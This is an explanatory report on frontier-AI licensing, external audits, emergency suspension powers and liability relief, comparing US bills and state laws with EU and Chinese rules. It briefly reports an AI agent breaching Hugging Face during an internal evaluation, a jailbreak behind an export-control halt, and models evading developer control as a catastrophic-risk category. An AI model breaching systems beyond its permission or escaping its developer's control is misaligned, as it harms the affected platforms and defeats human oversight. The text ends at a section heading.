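# Licensing and external audit of frontier AI, and liability relief in exchange

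## What licensing, external audit and liability relief mean for AI

Licensing, external audit and liability relief are legal tools that governments can use to manage the risks of *frontier models*, the largest general-purpose AI models. Recent US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) during training. The *developer* is the company that trains such a model, not the people and firms that use it or build products on it. A *license* is official permission to do something that would be unlawful without it. An *external audit* is any examination of a developer or its models by a body independent of the developer. *Liability relief* is any rule that makes a defendant less likely to lose a lawsuit over harm, or reduces what it has to pay.

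Lawmakers have combined these tools in several ways. Some proposals would forbid a company to train, use or release a powerful model until outsiders have audited it. Others leave the audit voluntary and reward it with protection in court. Most American activity in 2026 has taken a third approach, which requires the largest developers to undergo external audits but lets them train, use and release models without waiting for one.

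Lawmakers are concerned with very large harms. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives, defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the bill's two lead sponsors. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the kinds of incident that count: a model helps someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

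### License, registration, certification and audit

People often use these words as if they were interchangeable. A restaurant shows the differences, since one restaurant can go through all four.

The owner *registers* by giving the city her name and address, which tells the city that the kitchen exists but doesn't mean the city has approved it. Her liquor *license* is a permission. She can't legally sell a glass of wine without it, and the city can take it away. *Certification* is a statement by a recognized body that the kitchen meets a standard, such as a kosher one. She may cook without the certificate, but she wants it because customers trust it. In an *external audit*, someone from outside visits the kitchen, opens the fridges, reads the temperature logs and writes down what they find.

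An audit produces findings, which somebody may then use to decide whether to grant a license or certificate. A company that has been audited may still have poor safety practices.

Audits also differ in what they test. Suppose a restaurant's food-safety plan requires staff to check the fridges twice a day. A *compliance audit* tests whether they did, while an *adequacy assessment* tests whether two checks a day are enough to keep customers from getting sick. Large AI developers now write similar plans, usually called safety frameworks, and the same distinction appears in the AI bills. A compliance audit tests whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass every year. An adequacy assessment tests whether the framework and safeguards hold risk to an acceptable level.

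The term "licensing" is also ambiguous about who needs the license, which causes confusion in this debate. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would only have to register with the Commerce Department, while the license would be for the auditor, called an *independent verification organization* (IVO). An IVO is an auditor that a government has licensed or designated as competent to assess AI risk.

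### How an injured person sues

If a customer falls ill after dinner and wants the restaurant to compensate her, she has to rely on tort law, because licenses and audits don't provide compensation. Tort law is the law of civil wrongs, and in the United States it is mostly state law. It gives her two main routes.

The first is negligence, which requires her to show that the restaurant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable restaurant would have, that this lapse caused her illness, and that she suffered harm for which a court can award money. The standard of proof is modest (more likely than not), but she has to meet it on every point, so her claim fails if she falls short on any of them.

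The other route is product liability, which allows claims against the maker or seller of a defective product. The court looks mainly at the product itself. A can, for example, may be defective because it left the factory with a hole in it, because the whole line has a bad design, or because the label lacks a warning. The seller is generally liable for the can with the hole, however careful it was. For bad designs, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which makes care relevant again. The law is unsettled on whether an AI model counts as a "product", and courts have always been somewhat reluctant to treat software as one.

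Causation will probably be harder to prove in AI cases than in food poisoning cases, which often fail because the customer also ate somewhere else. If a criminal attacks a water utility with a model's help, the people he injures would have to show that the attack would have failed, or done less harm, without the model. The developer will answer that the criminal could have found the same help elsewhere, and that the law should treat his crime, not the model, as the cause. Much of the evidence, such as usage logs and internal test results, is on the developer's own computers, and plaintiffs can get it only if their case lasts long enough for a court to order disclosure. An audit report could be the most valuable document in such a suit for whichever side it favors.

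If the plaintiff wins, the court awards damages for medical costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and in outrageous cases adds a punitive sum. A defendant that could not pay for the full harm it might cause is *judgment-proof*, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. This is a concern even for rich firms, because the harms in the FRONTIER Act's definition start at $1 billion.

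Liability relief can apply at any of these steps. A *safe harbor* is relief for a defendant who met a stated standard, such as passing an audit. The relief can be weak or strong. Under a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, the court must accept that the developer was careful unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. An *affirmative defense* is a set of facts that defeats the claim if the developer proves them. *Immunity* bars the suit or the liability regardless of how careful the developer was, apart from stated exceptions. *Preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law, can have a similar effect when the plaintiff's claim relies on the displaced law.

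### Three designs

**Audit as a condition of operating.** The developer may not go ahead until an audit is done and an authority has approved. Slow audits delay the model, so the developer has every reason to cooperate. The authority has reason to be cautious, since the public will blame it for a disaster it approved but will rarely notice a useful model it delayed.

When audit is a standing duty, a developer can operate without prior approval but must submit to audits at set intervals or continuously. A developer that refuses pays a penalty, which under the FRONTIER Act can reach $1 million per violation per day. Even after a damning audit, the developer can keep operating until an official acts. The FRONTIER Act tries to shorten that delay by requiring an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could then issue an emergency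 order.

**Voluntary audit rewarded with liability relief.** A developer that volunteers for an audit and passes gets some protection in later lawsuits, while one that declines faces ordinary liability. The strength of this incentive depends on how much developers fear lawsuits. A company that expects plaintiffs to fail to prove causation, or that could not pay a catastrophic judgment anyway, would gain little from the protection and might skip the audit. Protection that is worth a lot to a developer, however, takes a lot away from injured people.

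A legislature could combine these designs, for example by attaching liability relief to a mandatory audit, or by keeping a standing duty for most developers and requiring prior approval for a few activities. But the designs reflect different views of who should bear the burden of uncertainty, and much of the argument over particular bills is about that disagreement.

### From licenses for developers to audits

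On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should set up an agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capability. The agency could withdraw the license of a company that broke safety standards. He also asked for independent audits. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation. Under it, an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit applicants. The senators offered no relief from lawsuits in return and wanted Congress to make sure that people harmed by AI could sue.

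Congress did not enact the framework, and California took up the issue. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year, but it would not have required a license. The state attorney general could have sued violators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He added that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

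Despite that objection, Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, which also applies by size. This milder law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it drops the compulsory audit. California, New York and Illinois now all define a frontier model by the same 10^26 figure, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in early 2025. Under its first version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer with a certified model would have gained protection against claims for personal injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

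In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal evaluation. Two days later, on July 23, House members introduced two bills. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The other, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a broader draft from June, so it was not simply a reaction to the news, but the breach gave its sponsors an argument for it. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, cited the breach in a statement published by Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and said that such incidents should not stay behind closed doors.

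By September, pressure was also coming from outside Congress. On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits and for standards set by the government instead of the companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published the letter. The White House preferred a voluntary approach. That month, the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, but AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that nothing in the accord is compulsory.

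Members of Congress have also proposed changes to AI liability, mostly to expand it. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists two bills that would create new rights to sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, one by Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy and one by Trahan. On October 7 a House Democrat released another draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Grande reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026). The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no liability relief. The exchange of audits for court protection, which was central to SB 813 in 2025, therefore has little visible support in the main federal proposals.

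### Where the laws and bills stand in December 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed **Illinois SB 315** into law on July 6, 2026, after a unanimous vote in the state House. OpenAI endorsed the bill. From January 1, 2028, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to Mondaq's analysis. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. Whistleblowers are the only private individuals who can sue under it, so an injured person would still have to bring an ordinary tort claim.

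**California's SB 813 and AB 1405** also became law when Governor Newsom signed them in September 2026. CBS News, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, describes the final version of SB 813 as a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The governor's office calls the two laws the nation's first standards for such audits. This is compatible with the Illinois claim, because Illinois was the first state to require developers to have an audit and California was the first to regulate how AI auditors should work. Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards, and because the field is so young, some of those standards could come from the California rules.

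At the federal level everything is still a proposal, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in late November. The midterm elections have changed who will decide on these proposals. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and take control in January, while Trump, who dislikes anything that might slow the industry, remains president.

**The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)** was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and had seen no further action by early September, according to *US HB9925* (2026) from the bill-tracking service LegiScan. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, by Crowell & Moring's count. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will very likely have to reintroduce it.

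As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says it targets the California, New York and Illinois statutes. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would instead preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. A week later, Broadband Breakfast found no accompanying bill text. Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without the bill's other lead sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte. He has not signed on to the changes. Ted Lieu, who wrote the AI Kill Switch Act and is the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a separate auditing bill that would also leave states free to go further.

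In September, Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, were negotiating an AI safety bill. On September 10 Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that a bill might come the following week. The negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They also wanted to let the federal government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws, as Stan wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*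 (2026), doubted that the senators could introduce a bill before the election. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On December 4 AP reported that Congress still had not agreed on the core of a bill, or on whether it should override state law.

**Anthropic's draft bill** is the least official of the group. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has shared it privately with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts described it as an early draft on November 5 in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer and its models. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The draft would also override some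 state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which puts it closer to the FRONTIER Act of July than to the version Trahan is now writing.

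## What a developer may not do without permission

A rule that requires permission must specify who needs it, for which act, from whom, and what happens if the decision is late. The AI proposals disagree on all four points. Some would keep a finished model off the market until officials have reviewed it, while others would let officials intervene only after something has gone badly wrong.

### Who the rules cover

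Nearly every proposal starts by counting the operations used in training, or *training compute*. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb, which multiplies the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the tokens (fragments of text) in the training data:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model on 17 trillion tokens, using all of its 1 trillion parameters on every token, takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations. This is just over the 10^26-operation threshold in recent US laws and bills.

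Compute is a convenient test because the developer knows the figure before training starts. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could reach that ability with 1.25 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, and the law would no longer cover the model. Neither of the main federal bills deals with this well. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but never lower them. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

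Most proposals add a financial test to spare small firms.

| Law or proposal | Training compute | Financial test |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, any frontier developer | over 10^26 | none |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | over 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue above $50 million **and** at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | over 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion in AI spending |
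| Risk Evaluation Act | over 10^26 | none |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | "very large models" | yearly AI revenue above $500 million **or** AI research spending above $1 billion |
| Illinois SB 315 (audit duty) | over 10^26 | yearly revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | over 10^25 | none |

Whether a developer must meet every test or only one affects which rules apply to it. A laboratory that had raised several billion dollars and spent $2 billion on training but sold nothing would fail the FRONTIER Act's revenue test, so it would not count as large. It would have to publish a report when it released a model and disclose serious incidents, but it would not have to register or hire an auditor. The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describe it, would cover the same laboratory because of its spending. The FRONTIER Act also counts the revenue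 of affiliates, so a laboratory inside a big technology group could not avoid the rules for large developers by selling nothing itself.

### Which act needs permission

A government can intervene before training, before the developer's own staff use the model, before release, or before a later modification.

Requiring permission before training covers the most activity, but the regulator would have no model to test. It would have to judge the developer's plans for how to guard the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, what tests to run along the way, and when to stop. At release, the regulator can test a finished model, but some of the harm may already have happened. OpenAI's agent breached Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation, and a rule that applies only to release could not have prevented that.

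Any regime that controls only release therefore leaves a gap for internal use. Congress has started to notice this. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Representative Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

Modification matters because a developer can undo the safeguards that testers examined by connecting a model that has passed every test to new tools, or by letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). But if every small update needed approval, the regulator could not keep up. The FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how the developer deploys the model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new fine-tuning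 capability, a release of weights and a new feature.

### Proposals that make release wait

Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the early academic case for strong controls in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that the developer can't reliably prevent misuse once the model is in use, and that the abilities spread because others steal, copy or reproduce the model. If all three are true, a penalty after the harm is done comes too late, and the government needs a way to act earlier.

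"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposes safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some way of making developers comply. For compliance, it considers letting a supervisory authority punish violations and requiring a license to deploy a model, and possibly to develop one. It presents licensing as an option, not a finished design, and acknowledges that licensing could slow innovation or let the industry capture its regulator. It suggests 10^26 training operations as an example of a threshold above which the rules would apply.

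**The Risk Evaluation Act**, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, resembles a license. It would forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a new Energy Department testing program. The developer would have to hand over the model's code, weights, training data and design details on request. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

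But the bill doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet. The department would test the model and give the developer a report on its risks, and a developer that had cooperated fully could then release the model even if the report was terrible. In effect, the bill requires developers to provide information and bans those who refuse from releasing their models. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) says the bill gives the department no formal regulatory power but creates a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The bill partly provides for that growth, since it would require the department to send Congress recommendations within 360 days, including on licensing.

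The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. If the department is still testing on the planned release date, the developer could argue that it has "participated" and may go ahead. The department could answer that participation lasts until the tests end. With at least $1 million a day at stake, most developers would probably wait.

**Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act** comes closer to requiring permission. Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on November 10, 2026, with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical,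 biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30.

The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer wants officials to do this work because he thinks outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances. In *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he told CBS News that the government should be the one to approve a model or ask for changes.

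China already has something like a licensing system for public generative AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The filing is formally a registration, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has treated it as a condition of public launch. The measures set no deadline for the regulator to respond, so a slow review keeps the service off the market.

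These measures don't cover research or internal use if the developer doesn't offer the service to the public in mainland China. The technical standard for the assessment covers discrimination, privacy and reliability, but it begins with content that violates "core socialist values". China shows that a state can make many AI services wait for official acceptance, but it is much weaker evidence that such a requirement catches models capable of catastrophic harm, because the assessment concentrates on other things.

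### Proposals that let release go ahead

Under section 4(k) of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement contains only the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts. The developer renews it every year, or sooner if the model changes hands or the facts change. The bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete and truthful statement, so the developer controls whether it meets the condition.

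The penalty for operating without a license is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for a full year. That is a small amount for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which would worry the developer more.

The bill requires only auditors to hold a license. A very large developer must retain a licensed auditor (an IVO), which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill does not make a favorable report a condition of release. After an unfavorable report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response, and the IVO then gives its opinion of that response.

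A bad report could still block a release in two ways, both uncertain. First, a large developer must comply with its own published safety framework. If the developer promises there not to release a model that an outside assessor has failed, releasing it would break the law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. But the developer writes that promise itself and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

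The other route to an approval requirement is rulemaking. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules on when corrective action is mandatory. An ambitious official could try to use this power to make release depend on an auditor's approval, which the bill as introduced does not do. Developers would almost certainly sue, and they could point out that Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

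#### The emergency order

Section 8 gives the commerce secretary the bill's strongest power. If he finds that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", he can suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. The order can be narrow, for example blocking one group of users or one means of access.

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
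2. Within 10 days the developer may ask for a hearing. The secretary has 30 days from that request to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, before then.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for further periods of up to 90 days, each time on a new finding.

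Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and a willful violator can go to prison for up to 10 years. A suspension order also covers any version the developer makes by modifying the model, even slightly and under a new name, and any later model the developer trains largely on the suspended model's outputs.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, only the risk has to be imminent, and the harm could be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly, and the word's meaning is one of the first things a suspended developer would litigate.

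#### A judge first, or the market first

Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department go to a federal judge before blocking a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the threat would have to be imminent, be as large as a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If the department were slow, the model would stay in use. The article also notes that a company the rules would cover wrote the draft, which is a good reason to examine the threshold closely. Evidence that a billion-dollar harm is imminent is rare until the harm is very close.

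**The EU AI Act** regulates finished systems differently from the models inside them. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, haven't taken effect yet. When they do, a provider will have to complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before selling such a system. In most cases the provider will do the check itself, though some products will need an outside body. A substantial modification will require a new assessment.

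By contrast, a provider can release a general-purpose model without the European Commission's approval. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model and reduce its systemic risks. The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

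### The improvised halt of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order expressly ruled out using the arrangement to require licenses, preclearance or permits.

Ten days later, the government restricted access to two models anyway. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that an export-control directive received on June 12 required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive didn't order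 a general shutdown. But Anthropic reportedly couldn't verify its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Export rules normally control who receives goods or technology. Here the Commerce Department in effect used them to recall a product that Anthropic had released widely that week. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

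The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, also reported the company's claim that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases. These claims come from a company that lost sales because of the directive. Without published findings from the government, outsiders can't tell whether officials overreacted or knew something Anthropic didn't.

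The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The halt had lasted 18 days. During the halt, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Without a licensing law, developers were still exposed to export controls, a power that Congress had written for another purpose, with no stated test for getting the model back. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent a repeat by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But because the clause covers only that ground, officials who described their concern as an ordinary matter of national security could argue that section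 8 did not apply and use export controls again. The bill would then restrict the government most in the gravest cases. Anthropic's draft, as press and lawyers describe it, is broader and would bar any other agency from suspending a model at all.

### One model, four dates

Suppose that in January a very large American developer starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its engineers begin using the model in May. The company releases it to the public on August 1, and on October 1 it lets customers fine-tune it. Assume each proposal is already in force and the company has completed the required paperwork.

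| Regime | January: training | May: internal use | August: release | October: fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full licensing (2023 option) | Can stop it, if training needs a license | Can stop it, if the license covers use | Can stop it until approval | Depends on the license terms |
| Risk Evaluation Act | No | No | Only if the developer withholds cooperation | Same as August |
| American AI Security Act | No | No | Holds it for 30 to 60 days, longer if the developer rejects NSA recommendations | Same, if the change is substantial |
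| China's measures | No | No | Holds a public service until the regulator accepts it | Possibly, for a major change |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency order only | Emergency order only | Emergency order only | Emergency order only |
| Anthropic's draft | Unclear | Court order only | Court order only | Court order only |
| EU AI Act | No | Generally no | No advance approval; the Commission can restrict or withdraw it | Same as August |

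Under Gottheimer's bill, the company would have to give the NSA access by July 2 to release on August 1, or by June 2 to allow for the extension. For the October version, the deadline allowing for the extension would be August 2, the day after the company released the first version.

The FRONTIER Act would not require such a wait, but officials might learn about the model late. Large developers would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use at least every three months. Engineers could therefore use the model from May until nearly August before a routine summary mentioned it. Developers would have to report a serious incident to the department within 72 hours, and the IVO might raise an alarm sooner.

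Suppose the IVO concludes on August 10 that the released model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. It must refer the matter to the secretary by August 13. If the secretary serves a provisional order on August 14, it expires by September 28. A final order on September 27 would last until December 26 and cover the fine-tuned versions the company had planned for October. The public would still have had the model for about two weeks. The NSA might have found the same problem in July, before anyone outside the company could use the model, but only if its tests were good enough.

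### Delay and the advantage to incumbents

Sixty days is a long time for an AI company to wait for a review. According to an October 2026 opinion piece on Common Dreams, Anthropic's draft prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of product launches as part of staying at the frontier. If a developer released a substantially changed model every two months, each version would reach customers one or two months late. Reviews can also delay safety improvements. If a fix for a dangerous flaw counts as a substantial modification, the flawed version may stay in use while the NSA reviews the corrected one.

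A deadline limits the delay, but the rule for a missed deadline matters more. If the developer still needs approval after the deadline passes, an understaffed agency can block a model without finding anything wrong with it. If the developer may then release the model, as in Gottheimer's bill, the same agency can let a dangerous one through because it didn't finish the review in time. A legislature has to decide which mistake it fears more. Allowing release after a missed deadline seems the better rule for most models, since most will turn out to be tolerable. It looks reckless for the few with worrying early results, and a sensible law could let the reviewer pause the deadline for those.

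Some opponents argue that any delay helps China or a less careful competitor. The opinion piece on Common Dreams replies that this is a collective-action problem that countries can solve with agreements and monitoring, made easier because few factories make the most advanced chips. That may be right in the long run, but the United States and China have no such agreement, so it doesn't help a company that has to wait this year while a foreign competitor doesn't.

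Review could favor incumbents because it costs a large company about as much as it costs a newcomer. A large company can easily afford staff with security clearances and lawyers who know the NSA, but they are a serious expense for a newcomer. A company that already has models on the market can also keep selling them while its next one awaits approval, whereas a newcomer with a single product has nothing to sell in the meantime.

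The FRONTIER Act's financial tests address much of this, because the most expensive duties fall on firms with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. The Risk Evaluation Act has no financial test. It also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in commerce, so a startup that adapts someone else's model could have the same duty to cooperate as the company that trained it, and face the same minimum fine for failing to do so.

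### Open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. This makes the model close to impossible to suspend, whereas suspending one that runs on the developer's own servers is simple, as Anthropic showed on June 12. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. It could make the company take down its own copy, but it would not affect a copy on a stranger's computer in another country.

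For these models, a check before release is much more useful than a power to intervene afterwards. The Risk Evaluation Act partly reflects this by counting an open-source release as deployment. The FRONTIER Act counts a release of weights as a substantial modification, so the developer has to publish a new transparency report before or at release, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. If our developer published the weights on October 1 instead of opening fine-tuning, the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk and issue an order before that day, because a later order would have little effect.

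Supporters of open models reply that a permission rule would push developers to keep their weights private, since no honest developer can promise to control what strangers do with a download. Outside researchers would lose a way to study the models, and small firms would depend more on a few large suppliers. These losses are real, so the threshold should be high enough that a license covers only the handful of models whose publication could do catastrophic harm. But they don't justify releasing those few models unchecked, and the best argument for requiring permission first is that a release can't be undone.

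### Free speech and prior restraint

An American licensing law would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courls call a government order that forbids speech in advance a *prior restraint* and presume it unconstitutional. In *Bernstein v. United States*, export rules required a mathematician to get a license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but left room for the government to regulate what code does.

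Courts have not settled whether model weights or a model's answers are protected speech. Weights are billions of numbers that no person reads for their meaning, so a government lawyer would compare the model to a machine. That argument is strongest for a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself. It is weaker when officials object to the information a model gives people, because then they are regulating content. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by excluding information that is already publicly accessible in similar form.

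If they do, the procedure will matter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period, must go to court promptly to keep a ban in place, and must carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft fits these requirements best, because the government must persuade a judge before it can stop anything. Gottheimer's bill has the fixed period, but the available accounts don't mention a duty to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary acts first and the developer has to sue. Except for constitutional challenges, no court could review the provisional order during its 45 days, and a court would then ask only whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. The Risk Evaluation Act sets no time limit. Its defenders would answer that it only requires developers to cooperate with testing, and that no official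 can reject a model for the content of its output.

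## What an external auditor examines and can establish

An auditor can carry out a compliance audit, conduct an adequacy assessment, or test the model itself. People call all three audits, but a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model helps with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that would let a biology student make one. A tester sends the newest model a thousand dangerous requests and records which ones it answers. A compliance auditor looks for evidence that the developer ran its own tests before release, and that the person who could stop the release saw the results. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor asks whether the promise itself makes sense, since students may be the wrong people to worry about if the model also saves an experienced virologist two years of work.

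This developer's model could refuse all thousand requests and its records could be immaculate, and it could still fail the adequacy assessment.

| Examination | Question | Main evidence | Where it appears in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model test | What can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | Responses to test requests, attempts to defeat safeguards | Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but no set test exists |
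| Compliance audit | Did the developer follow its framework? | Records, internal controls | Illinois SB 315; FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) |
| Adequacy assessment | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? | All of the above, plus judgment about likely threats | FRONTIER Act, section 5 |

### The compliance audit

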